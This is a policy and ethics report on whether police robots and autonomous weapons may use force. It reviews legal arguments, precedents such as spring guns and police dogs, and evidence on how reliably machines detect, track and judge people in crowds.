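Most of his argument is about killing in war. In *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, Heyns (2016) argues that the reasons are even stronger in policing, because police have a duty to protect the public and the rules on their use of force call for more personal judgment. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) also treats autonomous weapons as a policing problem, since human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war.

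### Judging this person, now

The first premise fits policing better than war. A soldier may attack a man because he belongs to the enemy's forces, even if he is no danger at that moment. Police have no comparable category of people they may attack. According to Heyns's report to the United Nations, police have a much stronger duty to consider the circumstances of each case, including what the person intends. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* calls this a duty to individuate the use of force.

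Whoever programs an autonomous weapon has to decide in advance when it may use force, so the decision is about a type of situation rather than a particular person. Heyns compares this with a mandatory death penalty, in which legislators condemn everyone who meets certain criteria and the judge can't consider whether this defendant deserves to die. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because this would violate the dignity of the people on board. Heyns himself also objects that the legislators had decided beforehand, in a hypothetical case, that such people could be killed.

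His 2014 report mentions a smaller-scale example of the problem, a system developed by Germany's VDI Technologiezentrum that releases tear gas when somebody ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area. A burglar would set it off, but so would a deaf man or a lost child who doesn't understand the warning. A guard watching a camera feed could tell the burglar from the other two.

A better machine might be able to tell them apart too. Its designers would set the rule in advance, but the machine would apply it to what its sensors detect at the time. The death-penalty comparison is also weaker than it looks. A mandatory sentence is unjust largely because it forces the judge to ignore facts that matter, and a machine that considered those facts wouldn't share that fault. Heyns answers that reality is too varied for any program to do justice to every case. He may be right, especially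 about people's intentions, but this is a claim about what machines can do, so it belongs to the first of his two questions, whose answer may change.

Officers don't always deliberate. Many shoot on training and reflex in less than a second. Heyns allows for this in war by requiring deliberation only somewhere in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack, not for every shot. That rule would be loose for police, because a chief who had thought carefully about when to switch on an autonomous sprayer could claim to have deliberated for everyone it sprayed. The requirement that a person decide on each use therefore has to come from the 2014 report's stricter police standard, which applies to each individual case.

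### Dignity

Heyns would object even to a machine that got every case right, because a person whom a machine selects becomes an object to be dealt with and has nobody to appeal to. A human attacker might show mercy. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943 and escorted it to safety, though he could have shot it down and earned a medal.

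Sharkey (2018) reviews differing accounts of dignity before asking what it adds to the case against killer robots. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter in Leiden University's repository, makes a narrower argument from dignity. It accepts that autonomous weapons may be able to follow the rules of war, but holds that dignity is violated unless humans make the decisions in which complex values conflict. On that view, a machine could perhaps lower a barrier in front of a running man, but a person would have to weigh his safety against a hostage's.

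Heyns overstates how clear it is that a machine wrongs its victim more than a careless officer does. If an officer sprays a woman in the face without looking at what she is holding, she has good reason to resent it, because the officer could have treated her as a person and didn't. A machine that sprays her by mistake can't feel contempt for her. If dignity depends on the attitude of whoever uses the force, the officer did the worse thing. Heyns can reply that the insult comes from the people who chose to put a machine in charge of her. But then the wrong lies in the decision to deploy the machine rather than in its use of force, and the harm to her eyes is the same either way.

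The point about mercy is stronger because it doesn't depend on any theory of dignity. Heyns describes two barriers to force. The law must allow it, and a human being must find it warranted in this case. An autonomous machine removes the second barrier, so it would lawfully hurt some people whom an officer would have let go. But officers also use force that the law forbids, out of fear, anger or revenge, and Heyns concedes that machines don't have these failings. Designers could build in restraint by setting a higher threshold for force than the law does, though he suspects that the weapons market would push it down to the legal limit. Evidence is needed to tell whether people do more good by holding back than harm by losing control.

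Heyns accepts that his view could lead to more deaths if machines became better than people at choosing targets. He compares it with the ban on torture, which most human-rights lawyers would keep even if torture saved lives in a particular case. In making this comparison, he assumes what he needs to prove. Torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim, whereas a net does the same thing to a man whether an officer or a computer launches it.

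Dignity also raises a problem for remote force decided by a person. In the 2014 report, Heyns wrote that using unmanned systems against striking mine workers could look like "less than human treatment", even with less-lethal weapons. He was discussing unmanned systems in general, including those with a human operator. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* quotes him as saying that remotely controlled systems "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as using minimum force and helping people who need it. Supporters of remote force who rely on his argument have to explain why a remote operator's involvement is enough to respect the dignity of the people targeted.

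### Someone to answer for it

Heyns describes the right to life as forbidding arbitrary killing and requiring accountability when it happens. Jailing a robot would be pointless, so a person must take the blame, and it is unfair to blame someone who had no control. Heyns had raised a similar concern about the police in 2014, asking who is responsible when officers are less personally involved in the use of force (Common Dreams, 2014).

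Existing law fills part of the gap. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew about, or should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits machines poorly because they can't commit crimes. But a police chief who sends out a robot known to confuse phones with knives is reckless, and is at fault even if no subordinate is guilty. Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, can compensate the victim without a court finding anyone guilty.

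That leaves the case where a careful chief deploys a well-made machine and it hurts the wrong person. There may be no crime or defect, only the rare error that everybody expected. A careful officer can also make a reasonable mistake and go unpunished, but an investigator can ask the officer what they saw and why they acted. Heyns thinks people at the outer edges of the decision can be blamed if they had real control, though he warns that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. So the third premise supports having a named person who answers for each machine. The simplest way to do this is to require that person to approve every use, but there are other ways.

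Heyns's standard is looser than the middle position. He adopts "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced into the debate on weapons. He thinks that programming a machine and being able to override it could be enough, provided the machine doesn't act too fast for a person to step in. That would permit some of what this report calls supervised autonomy in war, depending on whether supervisors stay alert enough to intervene. He rejects full autonomy in policing outright.

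### The turret in Hebron

In September 2022 the Israeli army put a remote-controlled turret over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022). The turret can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it would fire only the sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot stage, according to *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, AURDIP's repost of a Haaretz report. Twin turrets also went up over the Al-Aroub refugee camp.

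The maker, Smart Shooter, says that a person is in charge. Its chief executive, Michal Mor, says in the Associated Press' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* that a soldier chooses the target and the ammunition, and can lock the turret onto one person in a crowd, or even one part of the body. The gun fires only after software has assessed the wind, the distance and the velocity. Janes (2022) reports that the user of the company's drone-mounted version also locks on to the target, and the software then tracks it and times the shot.

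So the soldier decides whom to shoot, and the software decides exactly when. If the delay is a fraction of a second, this is hardly different from using a good rifle sight, and better aim could prevent someone from losing an eye. If it lasts several seconds, a young man may drop his stone or turn to run before the shot. The software fires when it calculates that the shot will hit, and the wind and distance it measures don't show whether he is still a threat, so the soldier would have to keep watching and be able to cancel. The soldier's share of the decision therefore depends on the length of the delay and on how the cancel control works, and Mor's assurance that there is always "a man in the loop" covers neither.

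Software may also influence the choice of target. The brochure for Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER* (2024), a remote weapon station, advertises automatic scanning and target detection. The company told Janes that the user can find a target "independently or using the detection system guidance", and company sources told Janes (2020) that safety features ensure that only the operator can fire the station. The turret in Hebron may be a different model, but if a turret outlines one man among fifty and the soldier accepts the suggestion, the soldier does much less of the choosing, despite still pressing the button.

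The army told the Associated Press that the system improves supervision of soldiers and lets them aim at less sensitive parts of the body. Residents of Al-Aroub said the turrets fire without warning and have repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. Hussein al-Muzyeen, a shopkeeper, said he kept every door and window shut. The Hebron activist Issa Amro worried that soldiers could misuse the weapon without being held accountable, even though a soldier fires each shot.

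The gas is a harder problem for the middle position than the software. A soldier who fires a sponge-tipped bullet has at least chosen a particular person to hit. Gas that drifts over a hillside also reaches people whom no one has judged, even if the soldier aims and times every canister by hand.

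## The case for letting a machine decide within limits set in advance

Gas can reach bystanders even when a soldier aims it, so someone who cares mostly about who gets hurt might conclude that tight limits on a machine matter more than a person at the trigger. If the limits were tight enough, the machine could perhaps act by itself. Few people have argued this for policing. Sinclair (2018) makes the fullest attempt in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*. He would let an autonomous robot use a weapon such as a Taser or pepper spray while it patrols beside a human officer.

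Sinclair's main idea is that the more autonomous a machine is, the less deadly its weapons should be. An officer operating a robot remotely would be allowed to use deadly force, but an autonomous robot could carry only weapons meant to be less than lethal, never a firearm, and couldn't patrol alone. Drones that circle high over a city couldn't use force at all. If an autonomous device wrongly killed or seriously injured someone, the police department would have to pay even if nobody had been careless.

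Sinclair also suggests ways to make up for a machine's weaknesses. Its makers could program it to do nothing unless every condition for using force is met, or let the human partner interrupt it. He calls such a device fully autonomous, but a device that the partner can interrupt has supervised autonomy.

### What the machine would add

One argument for letting a machine decide is that a robot doesn't panic. Reason (2020) predicted that people would make this argument, and illustrated it with the shooting of Philando Castile in his car by the police officer Jeronimo Yanez. A robot walking up to that car wouldn't have fired out of fear. American courts are lenient with officers who believed their own lives were in danger, but a robot has no life to defend. Sinclair concludes that self-defence is not a reason for a robot to use force. The remaining reasons are protecting other people and catching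 a dangerous suspect who is running away.

This is a good argument for using robots but a weak one for making them autonomous, because the operator of a remote-controlled robot isn't in danger either. The same goes for the video record, which Sinclair compares to body camera footage, because a camera records just as well when a person is steering. The case for autonomy has to rest on what remote control can't provide, mainly speed, a uniform rule and the need for fewer staff.

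Sinclair points out that a remote-controlled robot saves no staff, because it only moves an officer from the street to a control room. An autonomous robot could save some, but his rule that it must have a human partner removes much of that saving, except where officers already patrol in pairs.

Speed matters most when a second's delay could get someone killed, for example when a gunman is about to shoot a hostage. Police would probably want to use a gun then, but Sinclair wouldn't let the robot carry one. Most of the people a less-lethal robot would face, such as a man who won't leave a car park, can be asked again. The best case for speed under Sinclair's rules is a knife attack at close range, where a net or a Taser fired at once might save the victim.

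A uniform rule could reduce racial bias, since the software would apply the same criteria to everyone. Sinclair expects this to help a great deal, though he cites work on how bias gets into programs. A rule can also be unfair in the same way every time. The main advantage of a rule is that people can test it beforehand. A department could stage a thousand encounters, see whom the robot sprays, and change the threshold before anyone gets hurt, which it can't do with a recruit. However, if the rule is bad, every robot running it will make the same mistake at the same time.

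Sinclair's whole argument depends on the large assumption that sensors and software can judge a scene at least as well as a patrol officer. Reason objects that the argument assumes perfect ethics and execution. That standard is too high, since the robot only has to do better than the officers it replaces. But Sinclair offers no measurements showing that any machine meets the lower standard. AI has improved enormously since 2018, but somebody would still have to test the particular robot on the kind of street where it will work.

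### Few defenders

Few writers have followed Sinclair. Among recent ones, Hamilton and Shackelford come closest in *Robocops to the Rescue?* (2025). They want police robots because fewer face-to-face encounters should mean less misconduct. They credit robots with an "inherent technological objectivity", though they also discuss biased algorithms at length. But they recommend unarmed, friendly-looking robots, partly because military gear may make the police more aggressive. They also cite Sinclair as an opponent of force by robots, although his blanket ban covers only the high-flying drones.

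According to the Policing Project, others who defend force by robot tend to have an emergency in mind, such as a mass shooting, and often say they have no present plans to use such a robot. Their argument supports having the robot available, but doesn't require it to choose its target. The ACLU accepted remote lethal force in extreme cases, but said the country was "far from ready to contemplate" force by fully autonomous police robots. Spagnolo (2017), in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, attributed the shortage of scholarship to an apparent lack of practice outside war.

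Manufacturers have been less hesitant than scholars. In 2024 the Slovenian company OZ-IT announced PaintCam Eve, a home security camera that shoots paintballs or tear gas at intruders.

### What the limits would be

The owner of PaintCam Eve, a home security camera that fires paintballs, sets limits in advance by marking out a warning zone and an action zone, according to Homecrux. The Next Web (2024) reports that the camera gives a stranger a spoken warning and five seconds to leave, then fires if he stays. According to Core77, the owner can also set it to ask for permission by phone before each shot, so one setting determines whether it is an autonomous weapon or a remote-controlled one. Face recognition, which is supposed to spare family and friends, apparently comes only with the Pro version, according to Popular Science's *Startup pitches a paintball-armed, AI-powered home security camera*.

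A serious version would need at least six limits: a bounded place, fixed hours, a defined trigger, a warning, a cap on force, and conditions under which the machine stops by itself. PaintCam's publicity is vague about the last. A South Korean border gun, the SGR-A1, offers a better example. Spagnolo reports that it can recognize surrender when somebody drops a weapon and raises their hands. (Its maker, Samsung, disputes that the gun can decide by itself to shoot.)

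Suppose a heavy wheeled robot guards the only path to the transformers at an electricity substation. Its owners let it act only inside the fence, and only from closing time at ten at night until five in the morning. If someone crosses a painted line, the robot turns on its lights, tells them to go back, and waits 20 seconds. If they keep coming, it rolls across the path and pushes back about as hard as a closing lift door. It stops when the person retreats, falls or stands still, and in any case after two minutes, when a guard has to take over.

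The robot can't tell a copper thief from a drunk looking for somewhere to sleep, but this hardly matters, because the most it does to either is block his way. Engineers and firefighters would need a code to switch it off, since blocking their path to a burning transformer could do more harm than any push. If the owners added pepper spray, the same fence, operating hours and warning would seem much less adequate, because every mistake would cause someone pain.

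At a railway station at half past five in the afternoon, the same limits work like this:

| Limit | Substation at night | Station at rush hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | The fence keeps almost everyone out | Thousands of people have a right to be there |
| Hours | The site is closed | The robot can keep to a timetable, but the station is full |
| Trigger | Crossing the line is already suspicious | Crossing a line means nothing, so the robot must recognize a threat |
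| Warning | One person hears it and can leave | Nobody knows who is meant, and the crowd may block the way back |
| Cap on force | A gentle push does little harm on level ground | The same push can send someone off the platform |
| Stop | The robot sees the person step back | Other passengers hide the person or push them forward |

The case for limits set in advance is strongest where the machine has the least to decide. At the substation, the fence and the time of day already exclude most people who pose no danger, so the robot has almost nothing to judge. At the station, only the timetable still works as a limit, and it does little good. The robot would have to pick out the dangerous person itself, with all the recognition errors that involves.

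### Spring guns

Landowners used automatic force within limits long before robots existed. A spring gun is a firearm that an intruder sets off by touching a wire or opening a door. In 1820 an English court held that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood couldn't sue after stepping on a wire. Burke (1974), in *People v. Ceballos*, writes that the decision caused such a protest that Parliament overrode it seven years later. The new law made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to cause grievous injury, except inside a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise. Parliament thus still allowed spring guns within limits of place and time, though it no longer accepted a warning as enough.

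The best-known American case began in an empty Iowa farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 the owners, Edward and Bertha Briney, tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the gun fired and destroyed part of his shin bone. A jury awarded him $30,000.

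The state's supreme court upheld the award. In *Katko v. Briney*, Chief Justice Moore (1971) relied on the principle that an owner can't do with a mechanical device what he couldn't lawfully do in person. The Brineys could have used reasonable force against a thief, but not force likely to kill or maim him. A notice on the door wouldn't have made the shooting lawful. The trial judge had allowed an exception for intruders who commit a violent felony or endanger someone's life.

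The Brineys' trap had some of the limits that a modern robot would have. It worked in one room, had a defined trigger, and had a crude cap on force once they had lowered the barrel. It gave no warning and couldn't tell one person from another. But the Brineys would still have lost the case if it could tell a burglar from a child, because Katko was a burglar and the law doesn't allow that much force against a man stealing jars.

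Telling people apart would do more to address the objections Burke raised in California three years later. Don Ceballos had wired a pistol to his garage door, and it shot an unarmed 16-year-old in the face. The court unanimously upheld his assault conviction. Burke objected that trap guns endanger children, firefighters and police officers. Moore lists earlier deaths of this kind, including a Virginia policeman killed as he opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop and a boy killed at a chili stand. Burke also rejected a rule that would make the owner's guilt depend on who happened to open the door. A device that reliably avoided shooting people like the policeman and the boy would answer both objections.

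It wouldn't answer Burke's remaining point, that a person who is present may realize that deadly force isn't needed. To do the same, a machine would have to detect that the burglar is sixteen, unarmed and backing away, not just that he is a burglar.

The cap on force would therefore protect a robot's owner better than good recognition would. The substation robot probably passes Moore's test, because a guard may also stand in a trespasser's way and push back. A robot with stronger weapons could also violate Iowa's current criminal law. The Iowa Legislature's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a trap that is meant to be sprung by a person and can cause serious injury. It has no exception for traps that select their targets, though a defence lawyer would surely argue that a robot isn't a trap.

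*Katko* is about owners protecting property, so it applies most directly to private security robots, which is the comparison Meyerowitz (2019) draws in *Landmarks*. Police may do more than owners, such as chase and arrest people, but the principle would still limit them. A police robot could be allowed to do no more than the officer who sent it, and somewhat less, since it has no right of self-defence.

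### Police dogs

Police already use dogs that find people and use force on them without first checking with the handler. The handler shouts a warning and releases the dog into a building. The dog finds somebody by scent and, if it has the usual American training, bites and holds on until the handler calls it off. This is close to supervised autonomy in a machine, except that nobody can read the dog's rules or test it in a thousand staged encounters.

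Courts have accepted a good deal of error from police dogs. In 2010 Sara Lowry was asleep on a couch in her San Diego office after setting off the burglar alarm. Officers shouted that they would send in a dog, heard no reply, and released one that bit her on the lip. In *Lowry v. City of San Diego* (2017), a federal appeals court found the force reasonable. Another appeals court, in *Vathekan v. Prince George's County* (1998), had let a Maryland woman's lawsuit go ahead after a police dog attacked her in bed, because the evidence conflicted on whether the officer had given a warning. Both women were innocent, and the law gave great weight to a warning that neither could have obeyed because they were asleep. Robots that warn people by loudspeaker may run into the same problem.

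If the handler never meant the dog to bite anyone, the victim may have no constitutional claim. In *Dunigan v. Noble* (2004), a dog bit a suspect's mother during an arrest, and the court held that an accidental bite wasn't a "seizure", the legal term for police deliberately stopping or holding someone. The victim of a robot that hits the wrong person could be in the same position. California's dog-bite law makes the dog's owner, including a police department, pay an uninvolved victim without proof of fault, much as Sinclair proposes for robots. That law might not have helped Lowry, though, because the officers suspected whoever was in the building.

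Police dog bites sent roughly 3,600 people a year to American emergency rooms between 2005 and 2013. That figure can't be used to calculate an error rate to compare with a robot's, because it doesn't include how many of those bitten were the wrong person or how often police released a dog without anyone being bitten. Force by a partly independent agent can thus become routine without anyone keeping the records needed to judge it.

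The dog is a better precedent for Sinclair's robot with a partner than for the robot at the substation. A handler decides to search a specific building at a specific time for a particular reason, and is nearby to call the dog off. A sentry robot's owner may have made the last human decision weeks before the robot acts. The robot's one clear advantage is that a well-built stop button should work more reliably than a command to an excited dog.

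### The duty to judge each person

The main legal objection comes from Maya Brehm's 2017 briefing for the Geneva Academy. She uses the case law of the European Court of Human Rights to examine automated kill zones, areas where a weapon attacks anyone who enters. East Germany put mines and automatic guns along its border, told people where the forbidden zones were, and tried to keep them out. The court still found a flagrant violation of human rights. The killings protected nobody from violence, and the aim of keeping almost the whole population from leaving couldn't justify them.

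In a Turkish case, soldiers had mined the ground around their station for the legitimate purpose of protecting themselves. A boy named Erkan Erol lost a leg when he followed his sheep into the minefield. The area had a fence and warning signs, and the authorities had told the villagers about the danger. The court found these precautions "clearly insufficient", especially because the mines were on the village's grazing land. If a weapon can hit anyone who enters an area, the state has to keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill.

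Brehm argues that better recognition wouldn't be enough to solve that problem. Criminals have a right to life too, so correctly identifying a man as a criminal doesn't justify killing him. In cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, the court held that neither ignoring a warning nor apparently carrying a weapon was enough to justify killing someone. Yet programmers would use facts like these as triggers. Like Sinclair, Brehm notes that a sentry robot takes the guards out of danger, but she draws a stricter conclusion, that this removes a main reason for using deadly force. She concludes that outside combat, a person must be actively engaged in every use of force.

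Sinclair and Brehm disagree partly because they apply different bodies of law. He applies the American standard of reasonableness, under which a robot may be somewhat unpredictable as long as it is unlikely to act unlawfully. She applies human rights law, which requires that force be necessary against the particular person it is used on. A robot that is right 99 times out of 100 might meet his standard, but under hers, its record in those 99 cases would not justify unnecessary force against the hundredth person.

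Brehm applies the same rule to "non-lethal" weapons. A non-fatal injury may still amount to inhuman treatment. Even stopping someone without hurting them can become detention, which gives the state further duties towards them. She mentions a traveller held at an airport in Azerbaijan because of a database error, which an official corrected in time. A net-firing robot using the same database would have left the traveller tangled on the floor with no official to ask for a correction.

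Brehm's argument is convincing for nets, sprays and shocks, but less so for the substation robot. People accept locked gates and automatic barriers without anyone judging each person they stop, and a robot that only stands in the way is much like a movable gate. Brehm accepts that states may restrict movement briefly for good reasons, but she thinks the effects vary so much from person to person that someone still has to watch each case.

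Brehm leaves one possible exception, a scenario she takes from Heyns. A hostage-taker shows himself for a split second, too briefly for a human sniper to react, and a machine programmed to recognize his face fires. Brehm would require very narrow limits of place and time, constant human supervision, and a guarantee that the machine wouldn't hit a brother who looks like him or a hostage forced to hold a gun. People would already have decided that this man may be shot, and the machine would determine only when to fire.

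## Can a machine pick out the right person in a crowd?

Picking out the right person is much harder for a robot on a railway platform at rush hour than for a rifle programmed with one hostage-taker's face. If a man on the platform pulls a kitchen knife out of his bag, the robot must do several things to use force on him and nobody else. It must find the people on the platform, keep track of him when others walk in front of him, recognize the knife, judge whether he means to use it, and notice if he puts it down.

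Demonstrations provide little evidence that a machine can pick out the right person in a crowd. In most of those that EFF has seen online, drones crash into stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. This doesn't test whether a drone can keep track of a person when someone else walks in front of them, tell a phone from a weapon, or recognize surrender. Better evidence comes from benchmarks, which are collections of images or video with the right answers marked, and from the weapon scanners and cameras that schools, hospitals and transit agencies already use.

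### Finding people and following them

Software finds people with a detector, a neural network that draws boxes around people in a video frame and scores how likely each box is to contain somebody. It tends to draw several boxes around the same person, so most systems delete any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. In a crowd, this can delete the only box around a person who is standing behind somebody else.

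A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next. A common method assumes that each person keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction, predicts where each box should appear next, and matches it to the best-fitting new box. Many trackers also compare what the people look like. Wu, Teixeira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Head Anchor Enhanced Detection and Association for Crowded Pedestrian Tracking* that both methods work less well when people overlap heavily. Their system also looks for heads, which are blocked from view less often than bodies. This would help a ceiling camera more than a robot's camera at waist height.

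Similar clothes make the matching harder. *NOOUGAT* (2025) tests a tracker on videos of group dances, among other things, because the dancers look alike and don't move in straight lines. A block of protesters dressed in black would pose the same problem.

The usual test for dense crowds is a set of eight videos that *MOT20* (2020) introduced, with up to 246 pedestrians in a frame. *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) used four of them to measure how often software detects a person crossing a line. A crossing counted as found only if the software had the right person, direction, time and place. The work began with a study of tunnels in a football stadium, where the software missed many of the people walking through.

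| Videos and software | Found when the person was mostly hidden | Found when the person was clearly visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two MOT20 videos, three standard trackers | 39–47% | 98–99% |
| Two more MOT20 videos, same trackers | 19–33% | 93–95% |
| All four MOT20 videos, a tracker called BASE | 63–78% | About 99% |
| Stadium tunnels | 29% | 80% |

In the MOT20 rows, "mostly hidden" means less than a quarter of the person was visible, on average, during the second before and the second after the crossing. The stadium figures probably make the software look more accurate than it was, because the researchers couldn't reliably check there that it had the right person. BASE did better partly because its makers had tuned it on MOT20. It could also use later frames to fill in earlier ones, but a robot deciding whether to fire a net can't wait for later frames.

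He and colleagues also replaced the detector's boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. A tracker then found 96 percent of the mostly hidden crossings in the first two videos, up from 55 percent. So most of the trouble there comes from finding hidden people, which a better way of linking boxes won't fix. A real detector is unlikely to match the annotators' boxes, because they outline the whole body, including parts the camera can't see. People find these scenes hard too. Two annotators separately reviewed 34 of the mostly hidden crossings, and both confirmed only 18.

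A robot that loses track of the man in the grey coat will at least do nothing. Switching to somebody else, as the tracker did in the stadium videos, is worse. If the label "man with a knife" moves to a commuter who has just walked past the man, the robot can do everything else correctly and still catch the commuter in its net.

Several cameras can help, because someone hidden from one may be in full view of another. *A Multi-Drone Multi-View Dataset and Deep Learning Framework for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) describes tests with eight moving drones. The harder scene had 40 people in a 30-metre square, and the easier one had 10 people in a 15-metre square. Both had about one person per 22 square metres, so the harder scene tests detection around walls and pillars much more than detection in a dense crowd.

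### Recognizing a weapon

A weapon detector works the same way as a person detector, but a weapon takes up far less of the image. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists the small size of guns, poor video, changing light and similar-looking objects among the difficulties. Its system first checks whether a video contains a gun and only then locates it. Weapons are harder to detect in a crowd because people usually hold things below shoulder height, where other people's bodies block the view.

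A weapon detector can perform much better in tests than it would in a real station. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) found 90.2 percent of the weapons in 2,191 images it had never processed before, and 94.3 percent of its detections were right. But about four in five of those images contained a weapon, whereas almost no frame from a station camera does. If the detector made mistakes at the same rate on a station platform, most of its detections would be wrong, because there would be hardly any real weapons to detect.

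If each weapon image held a single weapon, the detector made about 95 false detections. A camera running at 25 frames a second takes 2,191 pictures in about a minute and a half. The full system therefore uses a stricter threshold and waits until the weapon has appeared in several frames. That should remove brief errors, but an umbrella handle that looks like a gun in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

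A person's posture can help a machine judge whether they are holding a gun, but it can also mislead. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), a detector mistook a student's book for a gun, and adding the student's posture corrected the error. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, a boy's hand movements helped set off the false gun alarm over a bag of chips in Baltimore County, Maryland.

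Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, measured how well software identifies knives in difficult photographs. The software, which British police already use, compares a photograph of a seized knife with a catalogue of 543 types and lists the closest matches. It scores higher when the correct matches are nearer the top of the list. In tests on knives that someone had already found and photographed, it scored 86.5 out of 100 on moderately difficult images and 65.3 on hard ones, which had odd angles, heavy obstruction or extreme light.

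Some newer systems add a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. These models reason well about a scene, but in 2025 they lagged behind specialized detectors at locating objects, according to *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025). It therefore makes sense to use both. The system in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) stores a short sequence of frames and has a vision-language model assess the threat in context. The paper also reports that earlier detectors were trained on foreign images and left out the blunt weapons found in India. A detector can't be relied on to recognize kinds of weapon missing from its training images.

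### Judging intent

Carrying a weapon doesn't make someone an attacker. A man with a knife on a station platform might be a chef on his way to work, and a man with a gun might be a plainclothes officer. To identify an attacker, a robot needs to predict what a person will do next, or at least recognize that an attack has started.

AI models are now very good at one version of this task. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, gave models 799 clips and asked whether a security operator would need to look at each one. A single model that takes in both picture and sound scored 0.968 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of reports that are right.

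Most of the clips came from films and online videos, though, and film directors point the camera at the violence. The labels also applied to whole clips, so a model that classified a riot as violent would be right even if nearly everyone in the clip was running away. A robot with a net has to identify which people are doing the harm.

One of the study's two human annotators relied on sound or speech in 86 percent of the clips they thought worth reviewing, and the other in 94 percent. Off-the-shelf sound software was much less reliable. At its stricter setting, it detected something violent in 76 percent of the shooting segments where an annotator had relied on sound, but in only 25 percent of the fights. A knife attack on a train platform may sound like a fight, with the added noise of an arriving train.

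Scores are lower on real police footage. Mustafa and Husain tested four systems on 27 recordings from British officers' body cameras. Each system had to identify when events such as a handcuffing, a search or the use of a Taser took place. The best system had an F1 of 0.63, falling to 0.50 on three recordings full of shouting or crowd noise. Nothing in the footage supported 13.6 percent of the events it reported. It also assigned 27.7 percent of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, for instance to a member of the public when an officer had spoken.

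Part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.63 exists because identifying when 16 kinds of event occur is harder than answering a yes-or-no question about a clip. The police recordings are also few, and most came from news outlets, which favour dramatic incidents. Still, they are closer to what a police robot would record. Neither study tested whether software can tell which of several people is about to hurt someone.

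### Noticing surrender

Once the robot has picked out the man with the knife, it has to notice if he gives up. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, explains why this is harder than finding an enemy soldier. The machine has to detect what a person is doing as well as what is there. Because the signs of surrender vary from place to place, it has to recognize the person's intention, and it must also tell a real surrender from a trick. Computer vision has improved enormously since 2015, so Sparrow's doubts about perception are more dated than his doubts about intention.

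His subject was war, where surrender at least has some conventional signs. When police tell a man to drop a knife, he may bend to lay it on the ground, which brings the blade closer to whoever is in front of him, or he may freeze in terror with the knife still in his hand.

*Pose2Drone* (2021) shows how a machine can read a gesture. The software finds the joints of a person's body, calculates the angles of the arms, and responds once the same gesture has lasted for several frames. It needs both arms to be visible, which suits someone steering a drone by waving in an open field. In a crowd, other people may block the camera's view of one arm, and after a loud bang many people may have their hands up.

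Designers could make the machine stop at anything that looks like surrender. Sparrow warns that enemy soldiers would exploit this by faking surrender and then resuming the fight. Police can accept that risk more easily because officers can be standing nearby, although a man with a knife may need only two seconds to attack again.

The question is still open in the debate about war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says autonomous weapons put certain people, including those who surrender, at unacceptable risk. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends the weapons against critics who think machines can't recognize signs of surrender.

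### Five steps in a row

Suppose the robot gets each of the five tasks right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90 percent. The robot would therefore get at least one task wrong in about one encounter in ten.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because smoke, bad light or a dense crowd makes every task harder at once, and a tracker that has switched to the wrong man passes him on to the weapon detector. This dependence alone wouldn't lower the overall success rate much. The robot would still succeed 90 percent of the time if the five kinds of error never happened together, and 98 percent if they always did.

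The 98 percent figure may be an average over many easy scenes and a few very hard ones. If a crowd lowers the success rate on each task to 80 percent, the chance of getting all five right falls to about 33 percent. No tracker in the table above reaches 80 percent when following a person who is mostly hidden. A buyer should therefore ask for the error rate of the whole chain of tasks, measured in the conditions where the machine will work.

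### One attacker among 50,000

A machine that classifies nearly every person correctly can still be wrong in nearly all its alarms if the base rate, the share of people in a place who are a threat, is very low.

Take a stadium with 50,000 people, one of whom is an attacker. The machine detects an attacker 99 percent of the time. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless people whom it wrongly marks as a threat, is 0.1 percent. It will then produce about 50 false alarms (0.1 percent of 49,999) and, on average, 0.99 true ones:

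share of alarms that are right = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 50) ≈ 2%

Fifty false alarms are a nuisance if each one makes a guard look at a screen, but a machine that fired a net at fifty spectators would be unacceptable. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 percent hardly helps, because it adds only a hundredth of a true alarm on average.

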